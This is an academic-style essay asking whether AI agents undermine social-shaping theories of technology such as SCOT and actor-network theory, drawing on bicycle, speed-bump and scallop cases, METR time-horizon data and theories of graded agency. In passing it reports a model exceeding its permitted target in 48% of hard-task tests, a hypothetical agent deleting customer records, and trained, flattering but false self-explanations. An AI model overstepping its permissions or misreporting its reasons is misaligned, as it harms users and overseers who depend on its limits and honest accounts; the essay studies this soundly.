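# Whether agentic AI undermines social-shaping theories of technology

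## What social-shaping theories claim and what AI agents do

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how people make, use and contest science and technology. Much of its work since the 1980s belongs to social-shaping theories, according to which social choices, and not only technical logic, determine what a technology becomes. Scholars developed these theories by studying bicycles, door closers, speed bumps and similar things. Software companies now sell AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. Scholars of technology and writers on AI risk disagree about whether theories based on artifacts that cannot plan can still describe one that plans, acts and helps build its successor.

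Social-shaping theorists set out to replace technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. A person can accept either claim without the other. The first is that each invention makes the next more or less inevitable, and the second is that new technology rearranges work, class and family life around itself. Commentators often cite Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists, though whether Marx was a determinist is a separate question. Innovation studies had a milder version, the linear model, in which basic research leads to development and development to production, and people outside the laboratory or the firm have little influence.

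Several groups of scholars developed social-shaping theories of technology in the mid-1980s. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the social construction of technology (SCOT) in 1984, Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman published the collection *The Social Shaping of Technology* in 1985, and Michel Callon and Bruno Latour were developing actor-network theory (ANT) in Paris. They all held that a technology can develop in more than one way at each stage of its history, and that somebody's choice, not necessarily a conscious one, rules out the alternatives. They did not deny that technology changes society, so an AI system with enormous effects on employment does not in itself contradict their theories. If AI poses a problem for them, it concerns where the choices come from.

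### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took their starting rule from the sociology of science. David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Applied to technology, the rule means that historians cannot explain a winning design by saying it was better and keep social explanations for the designs that lost. They need to explain for whom the winning design was better, and by what measure.

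Pinch and Bijker's main case is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, known as the Ordinary and later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Conventional histories trace a single line from it to the modern bicycle through Lawson's Bicyclette, which had a fairly low front wheel and a chain to the rear one. Pinch and Bijker instead describe many branching designs. The Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885) look like amusing dead ends only in hindsight. Manufacturers sold some of these "safety ordinaries", whereas the Bicyclette, the supposed ancestor of the modern bicycle, was a commercial failure.

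To explain why some variants survived, SCOT begins with relevant social groups, each made up of people who share one meaning of the artifact. The Ordinary's riders were young men "of means and nerve" who wanted sport. Women were a separate group because convention kept them off the high wheel but allowed them tricycles, and by 1890 manufacturers were exhibiting safety bicycles adapted for them. Anti-cyclists, who threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels, also count as a relevant group because the bicycle meant something to them, even though they didn't want to ride. The later restatement *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* defines a group as relevant if it explicitly gives the artifact a meaning, so a researcher can find the groups by looking for actors who mention the artifact in the same way. Each group has its own problems with the artifact, and in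 SCOT a problem exists only if some group has it.

The next step is to show interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups see different things, and different problems, in the same artifact. Pinch and Bijker's example is the air tyre. Some engineers saw it as a cure for the vibration of small wheels, others saw it as a way of going faster, and a third group saw an ugly object that would make low bicycles slip sideways on muddy roads. Design is flexible too, because there is no one best way to build an artifact. Rival makers tried to reduce vibration with springs in the frame and saddle, and were still marketing spring frames in 1896. A solution also doesn't have to be technical. The problem of riding a high-wheeled bicycle in a skirt could be solved by a different machine or by a different attitude to women wearing trousers.

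Closure follows when dispute over what an artifact is ends and one version becomes standard. It can be rhetorical, when the groups come to regard a problem as solved, perhaps because of advertising. It can also occur when someone finds a new problem for the artifact to solve, as happened with the air tyre. Racing cyclists did not much mind vibration, but according to the lecture notes *The Social Construction*, the tyre's speed won them over. Pinch and Bijker accordingly treat the "invention" of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898. By the end, people took the name to mean low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres without needing these specified. Disputes can reopen after closure. People could welcome the car in the 1890s as a cleaner alternative to the horse, but by the 1960s new groups saw it as a polluter.

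The bicycle study reconstructs events from magazines, advice columns and exhibition reviews, and its two authors call their model mainly heuristic, a way of bringing the relevant things to light. The study makes a strong case that the safety bicycle's success was not inevitable, but it is weaker on the tyre's own role. Racing cyclists changed their minds because air tyres really were faster, and that speed did not result from negotiation. SCOT can account for it only as something that cyclists noticed. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, identify the relevant social groups as "the agents" of the theory, whose actions show the meanings they give to artifacts.

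### The speed bump

ANT instead treats anything that makes a difference to a course of action, human or not, as an actor in a network. Latour's best-known example is the speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman. Suppose a university's engineers use a speed bump, rather than a police officer, to slow drivers on campus. Drivers now slow down to protect their suspension, even if they don't care about the students. Latour calls this change in the driver's goal "translation", and he uses "delegation" for the engineers' decision to give a policeman's job to a strip of concrete. The engineers also inscribed a "script" in the bump, which is a set of assumptions about who would drive over it and how.

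ANT's most disputed rule is symmetry. Callon and Latour borrowed the term from Bloor and broadened it to require that analysts describe humans and nonhumans in the same vocabulary, without assuming in advance which of them acts. Other STS scholars, including some sociologists of science close to SCOT, objected strongly.

The two theories therefore disagreed about whether things act decades before anyone built an AI agent. A SCOT study of the speed bump would look for the groups that see it differently, such as parents, commuters and ambulance crews. An ANT study would add the bump itself to the list of parties, because traffic speeds up when someone removes it. "Acts" here means only "makes a difference", so Latour did not need to credit concrete with intentions. The common complaint that social-shaping theories assume a passive artifact therefore describes SCOT fairly but ANT poorly. ANT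 has a different weakness, which is that its users already call the bump an actor and so have no separate word for whatever a planning machine has and concrete lacks.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Pre-training sets the weights. A training program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text and, at each step, adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but that alone does not make it useful.

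Developers then train the model further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or software that runs the model's code to see whether it works. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its strongest models, lists pre-training and reinforcement learning among the main ingredients. Reinforcement learning works best in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear.

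People choose the texts, the tasks and the grader, and the model's behavior results from the corrections made during training. No one writes down, at any stage, what the model should do in a particular situation. Developers try to determine how closely its behavior matches what people intended by testing the trained model and examining its training records.

A model on its own produces an answer and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a second program, the harness. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and to fix it. The harness passes this goal to the model with a list of tools, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. No person has specified the steps, so the model writes a plan: find the payment code, reproduce the fault, change the code, test it. It then produces a tool call, a line in a fixed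 format that names a file to open. The harness opens the file and adds the contents to the model's input, and the model uses them to produce the next step. If a test fails, the model may revise its plan and try a different repair. The loop runs until the model indicates that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. The model's weights usually don't change during the run, and information carries over from step to step through the growing input text.

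The same loop can operate an ordinary computer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records, installing and testing software, and troubleshooting problems that appear on the screen.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how much of this work an agent can manage alone. Its unit is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. In the method METR introduced in March 2025, researchers time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the form

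$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth in a year.

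METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

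The figure measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can run. An agent may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would, and at the horizon it fails as often as it succeeds. The figure also covers only work that someone has specified well enough to check. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Current agents can do a lot once someone has decided what counts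 as success, but how people decide that is a large part of what social-shaping theorists study.

### Three claims about agents

The argument that AI agents undermine these theories usually treats three claims as one: that the artifact plans, that it acts without step-by-step instruction, and that it influences its own development and deployment. Any of these can be true without the others. A chess program plans many moves ahead but has no influence on its next version. A thermostat acts without step-by-step instruction but does not plan. A recommendation system changes what people click on, and therefore the data that will train its next version, without planning to.

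Planning is a problem mainly for SCOT, which attributes purposes only to relevant social groups. The simplest way to predict what the agent in the online shop will do next is to assume that it picks a test or a repair for its expected effect. If that description is right, something other than a social group is steering toward an outcome. A defender of SCOT can reply that the agent's aims are indirectly those of people, because the user supplied the goal and the company trained the agent to pursue goals. This reply holds as long as the goal the agent pursues stays close to the one it received. ANT does not require actors to have purposes, so planning does not contradict it. But planning makes it harder for ANT to describe all actors in a single vocabulary, because a planner looks for a way around an obstacle, while a speed bump acts on every car in the same way.

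Uninstructed action is a bigger problem for ANT, or at least for its concepts of delegation and inscription. The engineers who laid the speed bump knew what task they were delegating to it. The developers of an agent also delegate the choice of steps, and some of those steps may surprise them. OpenAI tested what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Both sides can use this result. Critics of ANT can point out that presumably nobody at the company meant to inscribe this behavior in the earlier model, and defenders can reply that the company measured the fault and released a successor that did not show it on the test. Agents pose a smaller problem for SCOT's concept of closure. After 1898, the term "safety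 bicycle" implied a particular set of parts, but an agent's name specifies rather little about what it does, because the same model does different things with other tools and another goal.

The claim about influence over development and deployment challenges an assumption most social-shaping theories share, that those who shape a technology are separate from it. In SCOT, groups choose among variants. An agent that writes code or runs experiments for its successor is a variant that helps produce other variants. This also seems to support the first half of determinism, because a technology whose every generation speeds up the next looks much like one developing by its own logic. The resemblance is imperfect, though. Determinists hold that there was only ever one possible route, and a machine that chooses among several is as hard to reconcile with that view as a human committee that does so.

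Some evidence suggests that AI is already helping to improve AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup was probably due to AI's help in the research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Rivalry between firms, a social cause, therefore limits what outsiders can see of this process. This is more a practical obstacle for ANT than a theoretical one. ANT allows for influence that runs from a machine back to its makers, but its users trace that influence link by link, and many of the links at Anthropic are confidential.

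## The dispute over describing humans and machines in the same terms

Actor-network theorists describe a machine's influence on its makers in the same words they would use for one person's influence on another. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) is the best-known early defense of this practice. Callon describes three marine researchers' attempt to revive the scallop stock of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany, using the same vocabulary for the researchers, the fishermen and the scallops. Critics objected that a sociologist can interview a fisherman but not a scallop. An AI agent will answer questions, which changes the objection but does not remove it.

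### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

In the 1970s the scallops at nearby Brest had almost disappeared because of starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging, and the catch at St Brieuc was falling too. At a conference in 1972 the three researchers described a technique they had seen in Japan. Growers hang collectors in the sea, where larvae attach themselves and grow out of reach of predators. The growers later sow the young scallops on the seabed and harvest them after two or three years. Nobody knew whether larvae of the St Brieuc species would attach to anything.

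Callon divides what followed into four "moments" of translation. He uses "translation" more broadly than Latour does for the speed bump, to mean the whole process by which some actors come to define others and speak for them. In the first moment, problematization, the researchers made themselves indispensable. According to their reports, the fishermen wanted a long-term income, other scientists wanted knowledge and the scallops "wanted" to survive, and none of them could get what they wanted without an answer to the question of whether the larvae anchor. Callon calls that question an obligatory passage point.

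The second moment, interessement, means putting something between an ally and whatever else might claim it. For the larvae, the researchers used a line of fine-netted bags, which kept starfish out and stopped the current from carrying the larvae away. For the fishermen's representatives, they held meetings and showed graphs of the shrinking stock. In the third moment, enrolment, the parties accept the roles on offer. The researchers "negotiated" with the larvae by looking for calmer water and trying different materials in the bags, since scallops grew more slowly on straw and broom. Other scientists accepted the results provided the researchers credited earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed to everything in advance.

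Mobilization, the last moment, concerns who speaks for whom. About a hundred larvae had attached, and in November 1974 the researchers presented them to an audience at Brest as tables and curves. From then on, the researchers spoke for the whole species. Callon compares anchoring to voting. Someone counts the results in both cases, and a few larvae represent all the scallops in the bay much as a few delegates represent all the fishermen.

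The alliance did not last. In the following years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged up the young scallops the researchers had been protecting. Callon calls both events "dissidence".

Callon complained that earlier sociologists of science doubted everything scientists said about nature, but explained scientific disputes by social classes or professional interests as though nobody could question those. Symmetry was supposed to correct this, but it does not determine which shared vocabulary to use. Callon thinks there are infinitely many possibilities, and that analysts have to persuade their colleagues that they chose a good one. So far this is a rule about writing, which an analyst can follow without believing that larvae have intentions.

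Callon doesn't entirely keep to the rule of describing humans and nonhumans in the same terms. He explains the fishermen's raid by a preference, saying they could not resist a miraculous catch and chose it over a hypothetical future reward. He explains the empty collectors by currents, water temperature, predators and disease. He gives both events the same label, but only his explanation of the raid mentions what anyone wanted. This omission does little harm in St Brieuc Bay, where no one needed to know what the larvae were aiming at, but the aim of a machine that plans is often the first thing one needs to know about it.

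### Who speaks for a scallop

*Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) is named after the game in which players dash across a road in front of traffic and the last to go wins. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science had been daring one another into ever more radical doubt, and that Callon and Latour had now gone furthest. Harry Collins had himself taken part early on. He took Bloor's original symmetry rule to mean that sociologists should treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it", a 1983 phrase quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*. This reading leaves nature out of the explanation and keeps only how scientists argue with and persuade one another, which sociologists can study.

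Callon brings nature back into the explanation as one more actor. Collins and Yearley replied that sociologists have no method for studying a scallop's part in events. A sociologist can ask fishermen why they raided the reserve, but must rely on marine biologists to explain why larvae fail to attach. Collins and Yearley therefore argued that a theory that looked more radical than its rivals ends up repeating the scientists' own version of nature. They made a similar complaint about Latour's study of an automatic door closer, and accused both Callon and Latour of bringing back technological determinism.

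Callon's text gives them some support. Where nobody contradicts the researchers, he treats their statements as settled, and he writes that it is the researchers who eventually reveal whether anchoring exists. Elsewhere he is more careful and presents the explanation for the empty collectors as the researchers' interpretation.

In the same volume, Latour and Callon (1992) answered in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* that their critics had only one scale, with nature at one end and society at the other, so any step away from social explanation looks like surrender to the scientists. ANT was meant to explain how both ends come about. Callon's study starts in 1972, when there was no established fact about anchoring and no organized group of St Brieuc fishermen. Ten years later there were certified findings and an organized group with privileges to defend.

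This argument answers the philosophical charge better than the practical one. Even if nature and society take shape together, Callon still relied on others to report what the larvae did. His best evidence is the empty collectors. The researchers who spoke for the scallops badly wanted the larvae to attach, but the larvae did not, so the researchers were not simply inventing the scallops' behavior. A sociologist without training in marine biology can see that a collector is empty, but not why.

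### An agent that answers questions

Collins and Yearley's objection to Callon's account of the scallops is much weaker against an account of what an AI agent did. If the agent that repaired the online shop's payment code also deleted some customer records, a sociologist could read the harness's log of every tool call, restore the shop to its earlier state, and run the agent again a hundred times with different instructions or tools, without help from the company that trained the model. The sociologist could also count how many of those runs end in a deletion. This would make it easier to address, for agents, Callon's worry about whether a few larvae represent the species.

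The point is stronger when the question is why an agent acted as it did. The agent will explain itself fluently if asked, but the explanation is more output from the same trained model. Venturini (2023), in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how developers brought in human evaluators to judge models' answers after early models trained on web text took up racist stereotypes and, in some cases, hate speech. A developer could use the same method on a model's answers about itself, so a company with a stake in the agent's testimony can also shape it. The marine researchers could move their nets, but they could not train larvae to attach, so the larvae's failure to attach could show that the researchers were wrong. If a company rewards a flattering but false account of its agent's reasons, no contradiction will appear until someone compares the account with what the agent did.

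Venturini also asked ChatGPT to write about generative AI as Latour would have, and it produced a passage on how such machines are neither wholly of our making nor wholly separate from us. He thought the passage was a good pastiche but intellectually shallow. This illustrates another difficulty, since an ANT scholar who took the passage as a machine's account of itself would be reading ANT's own ideas repeated back.

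Collins and Thorne (2026) encountered the spokesperson problem in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* when they asked a panel of language models whether vaccines cause autism. Every model said no, but Collins and Thorne could not tell whether the models agreed because of the published research or because developers had corrected them directly ("by hand"). Few people outside the large AI companies can train a rival model of comparable strength or inspect a closed model's training data, whereas a skeptical biologist in 1975 could have hung a rival set of nets in the bay. Collins and Yearley feared that symmetry would return authority to scientists as a profession, but with agents that authority would go to a handful of firms.

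### What Collins thinks machines lack

Collins has spent much of his career on a separate reason for describing people and machines differently. In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he traces it to his first research project, in 1971, on scientists trying to build a new type of laser. Everybody with a working laser had spent time with someone who already had one, while the people whose lasers looked right but didn't work had not. Collins concluded that the ability spread by socialization, as a language does, and not as pieces of information. He came to call it tacit knowledge, which people pick up by spending time with others and cannot fully write down. In the interview he also blames the popularity of ANT for part of what he sees as the intellectual decline of STS.

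Collins and the computer scientist Thorne apply the idea to language models using the example of a fringe physics paper. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor that criticized the standard detectors for sending their light through a vacuum. One physicist remarked that the author knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had little record of achievement, the journal and its contributors mostly cited each other, and they considered papers against relativity outdated. Collins added that they also ignored it because a physicist's training directs attention to some journals and away from others.

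Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking to each other in small closed groups. Language models learn from text and take no part in these conversations. A model can reproduce a consensus once it is published, but at the research frontier, where little has been written down, it has no reliable basis for a judgment.

However, some of the physicists' reasons rest on facts that are written down. An agent with a search tool can look up an author's publications and find out who cites the journal. Collins and Thorne concede that models might stumble on similar criteria, but reply that a statistical test of relevance would rule out every radical idea at the start. The physicists ran much the same risk, and one of them acknowledged that they might be missing "an unknown Einstein". Although the case is good evidence of how physicists decide, Collins and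 Thorne report no trial in which a model judged the fringe paper, so it provides no evidence of how badly a model would do.

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a version of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse. In the standard problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, two of which hold goats and one a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant should accept, because the remaining box has a two-in-three chance of holding the car, compared with one in three for the first choice. All 20 models still advised switching in the post-apocalyptic version. Ten people all raised the possibility that survivors might prefer the goat, in which case most of them would keep their first box.

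The contrast is striking, but it is partly due to how the two men sorted the replies. They set aside four of the 14 human answers because these gave no explanation. The four included a bare "don't change" and a bare "yes", which was the answer the models gave.

Collins and Thorne conclude from this that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more down, and that they fail as soon as a question is new. In 2023 ChatGPT recommended switching even when the doors were made of glass. Later versions got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to online discussion of the puzzle or to correction by hand. But one of their own observations counts against their conclusion. Collins then invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

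The explanation also leaves out reinforcement learning in which software grades the output, where the correction depends on whether the code works, regardless of what people have written about it. METR's 27-hour horizon came from a new set of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with failure at every new question. Collins and Thorne have a partial defense, because they exempt what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They expect computers to contribute there. Checkable programming tasks may belong in that category, but choosing which fringe paper deserves a week of somebody's time does not.

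Their disagreement with actor-network theory (ANT) is also narrower than it was in 1992. They think neural networks have come much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human society, and they can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from their conversations, if someone first gives it a structured upbringing. The line between people and machines would then depend on who has taken part in such conversations, and companies could move it by building models that do.

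### Latour and the earth-mover

Venturini found only one text in which Latour wrote about AI at length, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers about the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Powers worried that if a mindless machine could pass, people might be passing by the same sort of trick. Latour did not share this worry. He suggested imagining a Turing test for shoveling, with a laborer on one side and an earth-moving machine on the other. Anyone could tell them apart, he argued, because the machine shifts tons. He thought people build machines to have something unequal to themselves, and he could not see why that inequality should suggest that machines were escaping or dominating anyone.

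He also thought the test was unfair because it isolated the contestants. After the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Latour described the match as one form of *Homo sapiens* against another. Kasparov drew on the chess world and centuries of play, and Deep Blue drew on the work of hundreds of IBM programmers and a memory full of human games.

Venturini extends this to generative AI. He points to the people behind a chatbot, including those who wrote its training text, the low-paid workers who labeled data, the evaluators who judged its answers, and the engineers and investors. He considers the machine that breaks free of its makers a myth, because nothing in the history of technology has ever broken free. He worries instead about how generative AI interacts with the recommendation algorithms of social media. Models produce content, people share whatever they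 hope the algorithms will promote, and the content that spreads is more likely to end up in the next model's training data. Models thus affect their successors unintentionally, and advertising determines which effects last.

Venturini's account is hard to fault as a description of where chatbots come from, but it is a much weaker argument that they cannot get out of hand, because his own comparison with people undercuts it. He points out that people are not self-sufficient either, since any city needs food, water and heat from elsewhere. Yet people who depend on farmers and power stations still overrule, deceive and conquer one another, so dependence alone can't show that a machine won't do the same.

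Latour's earth-mover also has a driver, who decides where to dig while the machine multiplies the driver's strength. An AI agent, unlike the earth-mover, chooses many of the steps itself. People have also become less involved since 2023 in part of the network Venturini described. He argued that machines can train against each other only where success is easy to define, as in chess, and need human judges elsewhere. Software now grades much of the training in programming and mathematics, so people still choose the tasks and write the tests but no longer need to judge each answer.

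*How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models* (Agirdag, 2026) argues that ANT's work on nonhuman agency could have helped people anticipate and interpret these systems, and even informed their design. Agirdag claims that social theorists had identified dynamics that later became technically important but rarely took part in designing the models. He does not claim that ANT contained a blueprint for a language model. ANT does deserve credit for asking, decades early, how to describe something that acts socially without a mind. But in 1998 its most famous author saw thinking machines as just better tools, and asking the question did not lead ANT scholars to expect that planning would be the hard part.

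### A rule for writers or a claim about the world

Symmetry is easier to defend as a method than as a theory of what exists, and the founding texts contain both. Callon treats it as a method when he says his vocabulary is no more valid than any other. But he concludes the paper by calling translation "the mechanism by which the social and natural worlds progressively take form", which is a claim about the world. Latour went further in a discussion of guns that Venturini quotes. He argued that someone holding a gun becomes a different person, and the gun a different object, because neither has an essence apart from what it does in combination with other things. Collins had faced the same choice about relativism. He told Fetz that until 1981 he thought he was proving that scientific knowledge really was socially constructed. He then decided that he could not prove it, but kept relativism as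 the right way to do the research.

The method runs into difficulty when a shared vocabulary leaves out something the analyst needs. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) is a useful test because it applies symmetry to groups of AI agents that interact directly. Campedelli wants criminologists to explain harm that arises among such agents by looking at the whole network, not only at a programmer's intentions. One example is pricing software in Germany's gasoline market, which learned to keep prices high without any instruction to collude. Symmetry helps here because an investigator who looked only for a guilty programmer would miss how this happened.

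Campedelli then finds that it is not enough. To separate generative agents from older, more predictable software, the article adds a "computational" dimension of agency, which covers making independent decisions and carrying out complex plans, and a legal dimension, because a court has to decide who is liable. Campedelli treats agency as a matter of degree, and speed bumps and scallop larvae would have almost none of the computational kind. A defender of symmetry can accept this by adding "plans" to the common vocabulary and asking whether the word applies to each actor, human or not. But this weakens Callon's rule, which applied the same terms to all actors, because the analyst would have to ask the same questions about every actor but could report different answers.

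Actor-network theory's claim about the world is that a thing is only what its relations make it. If so, a model's behavior should change when its surroundings do, and it often does. But in OpenAI's tests on difficult or impossible tasks, one model often exceeded its permissions and a later one never did. Assuming the two faced the same conditions, the difference came from the model. An actor-network theorist can answer that the weights are themselves a product of earlier relations with texts, graders and engineers. That is true, but once training ends, anyone with a copy can run the same weights on another firm's servers, and they will keep whatever tendencies training gave them. Callon's researchers could move their nets around the bay but had only one species of scallop to study. An experimenter working with AI can measure how much the model itself matters by swapping it while keeping the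 tools and instructions fixed, and then doing the reverse.

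## Theories that treat agency as a matter of degree or of attribution

In *Technik und Handeln* (2002), Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer set out a way for sociologists to ask the same questions about people and machines without expecting the same answers. They questioned both halves of a view they summed up as "humans act, machines only function", because people do a great deal out of habit and machines had begun to do more than repeat fixed movements. One of their examples is a software agent that receives an errand from a person, then searches databases, books the cheapest trip and pays for it without anyone having specified each step.

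That is close to how companies now describe AI agents, so some social theorists had already considered things that can plan. But the agents of 2002 mostly followed rules that programmers had written, and the same theory now has to account for behavior learned in training.

### Three levels, then five

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish three levels of agency. At the lowest level, something changes its surroundings. At the middle level, it could also have acted differently, whether it chooses from fixed options or generates its own. At the highest level, intentions explain what it does. People and machines can be at any level, and researchers have to find out which level applies in each case. A clerk and a program that make the same bank transfer both meet the condition for the lowest level, and the customer often can't tell which of them made it.

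The top level needs the most defending. According to Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, the two sociologists argue that human intentions are much less individual than people like to believe. Someone ordering a meal in a restaurant follows a script supplied by the culture, and the two see no compelling reason why software can't contain such scripts too. This argument works well for routine behavior but less well for actions that no script covers. One of Schrape's examples is John Boyd Dunlop, who developed the air tyre after years of handling rubber as a veterinarian. Schrape is interested in how anyone came to think of the tyre, whereas Pinch and Bijker studied how cyclists and engineers interpreted it once it existed.

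Schrape therefore adds a level for applying experience from one field to another and splits the middle level in two. The hammer, the navigation system and Dunlop in this table are Schrape's examples, and the other placements follow from the definitions.

| Level | What the actor can do | Place in the three-level scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effecting change | Alter its surroundings | Lowest | Hammer |
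| 2. Selecting | Choose among options fixed in advance | Middle | Digital thermostat, recommender system |
| 3. Generating | Find a new route to a given goal | Middle | Navigation system, coding agent |
| 4. Intentional action | Explain what it does by reasons that others recognize | Top | Most adults; coding agents are disputed |
| 5. Cognitive transfer | Apply experience from one field in another | Not separated out | Dunlop and the air tyre |

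The thermostat is hard to place. It seems to select when it turns the heating on or off according to the temperature, but in an old mechanical thermostat a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, which is not obviously more of a choice than a spring pulling a door shut. Schrape dates selection from the first hardware that algorithms controlled, so the mechanical thermostat would be on level 1 and a digital one doing the same job on level 2. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, has a more practical answer. Rammert puts an adaptive heating system on the third step, "re-active", of a separate five-step scale for technical objects, and argues that the word "agency" adds nothing on the lowest two or even three steps, because mechanical vocabulary covers everything that happens there. The word becomes useful when parts of a system search for new information and use it to change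 what they do.

A recommender system picks from a catalog that other people have filled, so it belongs on level 2 even if the catalog has millions of items. Yet it may have affected far more people than any coding agent. The levels describe how a thing arrives at its behavior, not how large its effects are, so a regulator who looked only at the upper levels would miss many systems with large effects.

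A coding agent that writes its own plan for repairing an online shop's payment code is clearly on level 3. Whether it reaches level 4 is unclear because the scheme is ambiguous about whether intentions are what an observer uses to predict the agent or what controls it. *Extended Creativity* (2025), which applies the three original levels to AI in creative work, describes the capacity for intentional agency as "often attributed rather than intrinsic". If prediction is enough, the coding agent already qualifies, since the easiest way to predict it is to assume that it has aims. If control is required, someone has to show that the agent's stated reasons produced its behavior, and training shapes those stated reasons too.

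In March 2025, Schrape allowed that chatbots may act intentionally in limited settings, but thought AI systems still needed a lot of outside control when transferring knowledge between fields. Models have since become able to complete much longer tasks. This doesn't refute Schrape, because completing longer tasks is different from transferring knowledge between fields, and Schrape thinks machines could conceivably reach all five levels. But Schrape's placement of AI systems on those levels describes the models of early 2025 and is a poor guide to later ones.

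The same object can also move up the scale. Rammert's example is a brake, which begins as a simple mechanical part, then gains a motor and a sensor, and on a high-speed train monitors conditions and starts braking by itself. A language model moves up similarly when a developer puts it in a harness. The level of agency therefore depends on the arrangement as well as the model, which is the central idea of relational agency. To illustrate this idea, Rammert asks who is flying when an Airbus takes 240 tourists to Tenerife, and answers that the flight consists of many actions spread over people, machines and programs.

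Schrape concludes that AI development is a social as well as a technical process, because a technology's characteristics come from decisions in research and from how people adopt it. The five levels don't establish this, because a company can decide to build a machine that generates its own courses of action, including some the company never decided on.

### Agency as a license

Rammert also gives a reason to doubt that inspecting a machine could settle whether it acted. Suppose one person's eye twitches at another across a room. If the second person winks back and the first laughs, they were flirting. If both look away, the twitch was a nervous tic that neither wants to mention. On this view, what the twitch meant depends on what the two people do next. The obvious objection is that the first person knew all along whether they were flirting, and people raise the same objection in the dispute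 over machines.

*The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024) goes further and treats agency itself as a social status, "a socially granted license to issue actions". People and institutions grant this license in ordinary practice and keep monitoring whoever holds it. On this view, the sociologist's job is to find out how people tell agents from nonagents, and when they start to classify an AI system as one or the other.

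Only some parties can grant the license. A state can, and Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), point out that California has both granted autonomous vehicles a limited license of this kind and revoked it. The owner of the online shop can do it on a smaller scale, by giving the coding agent access to the payment code and treating its changes as the agent's own work, to review and correct as one would a junior programmer's. The owner can withdraw the license by cutting off the agent's access, or by deciding that a bad change was a product fault and complaining to the company that sold the agent. The second way changes the software's standing without changing the software itself.

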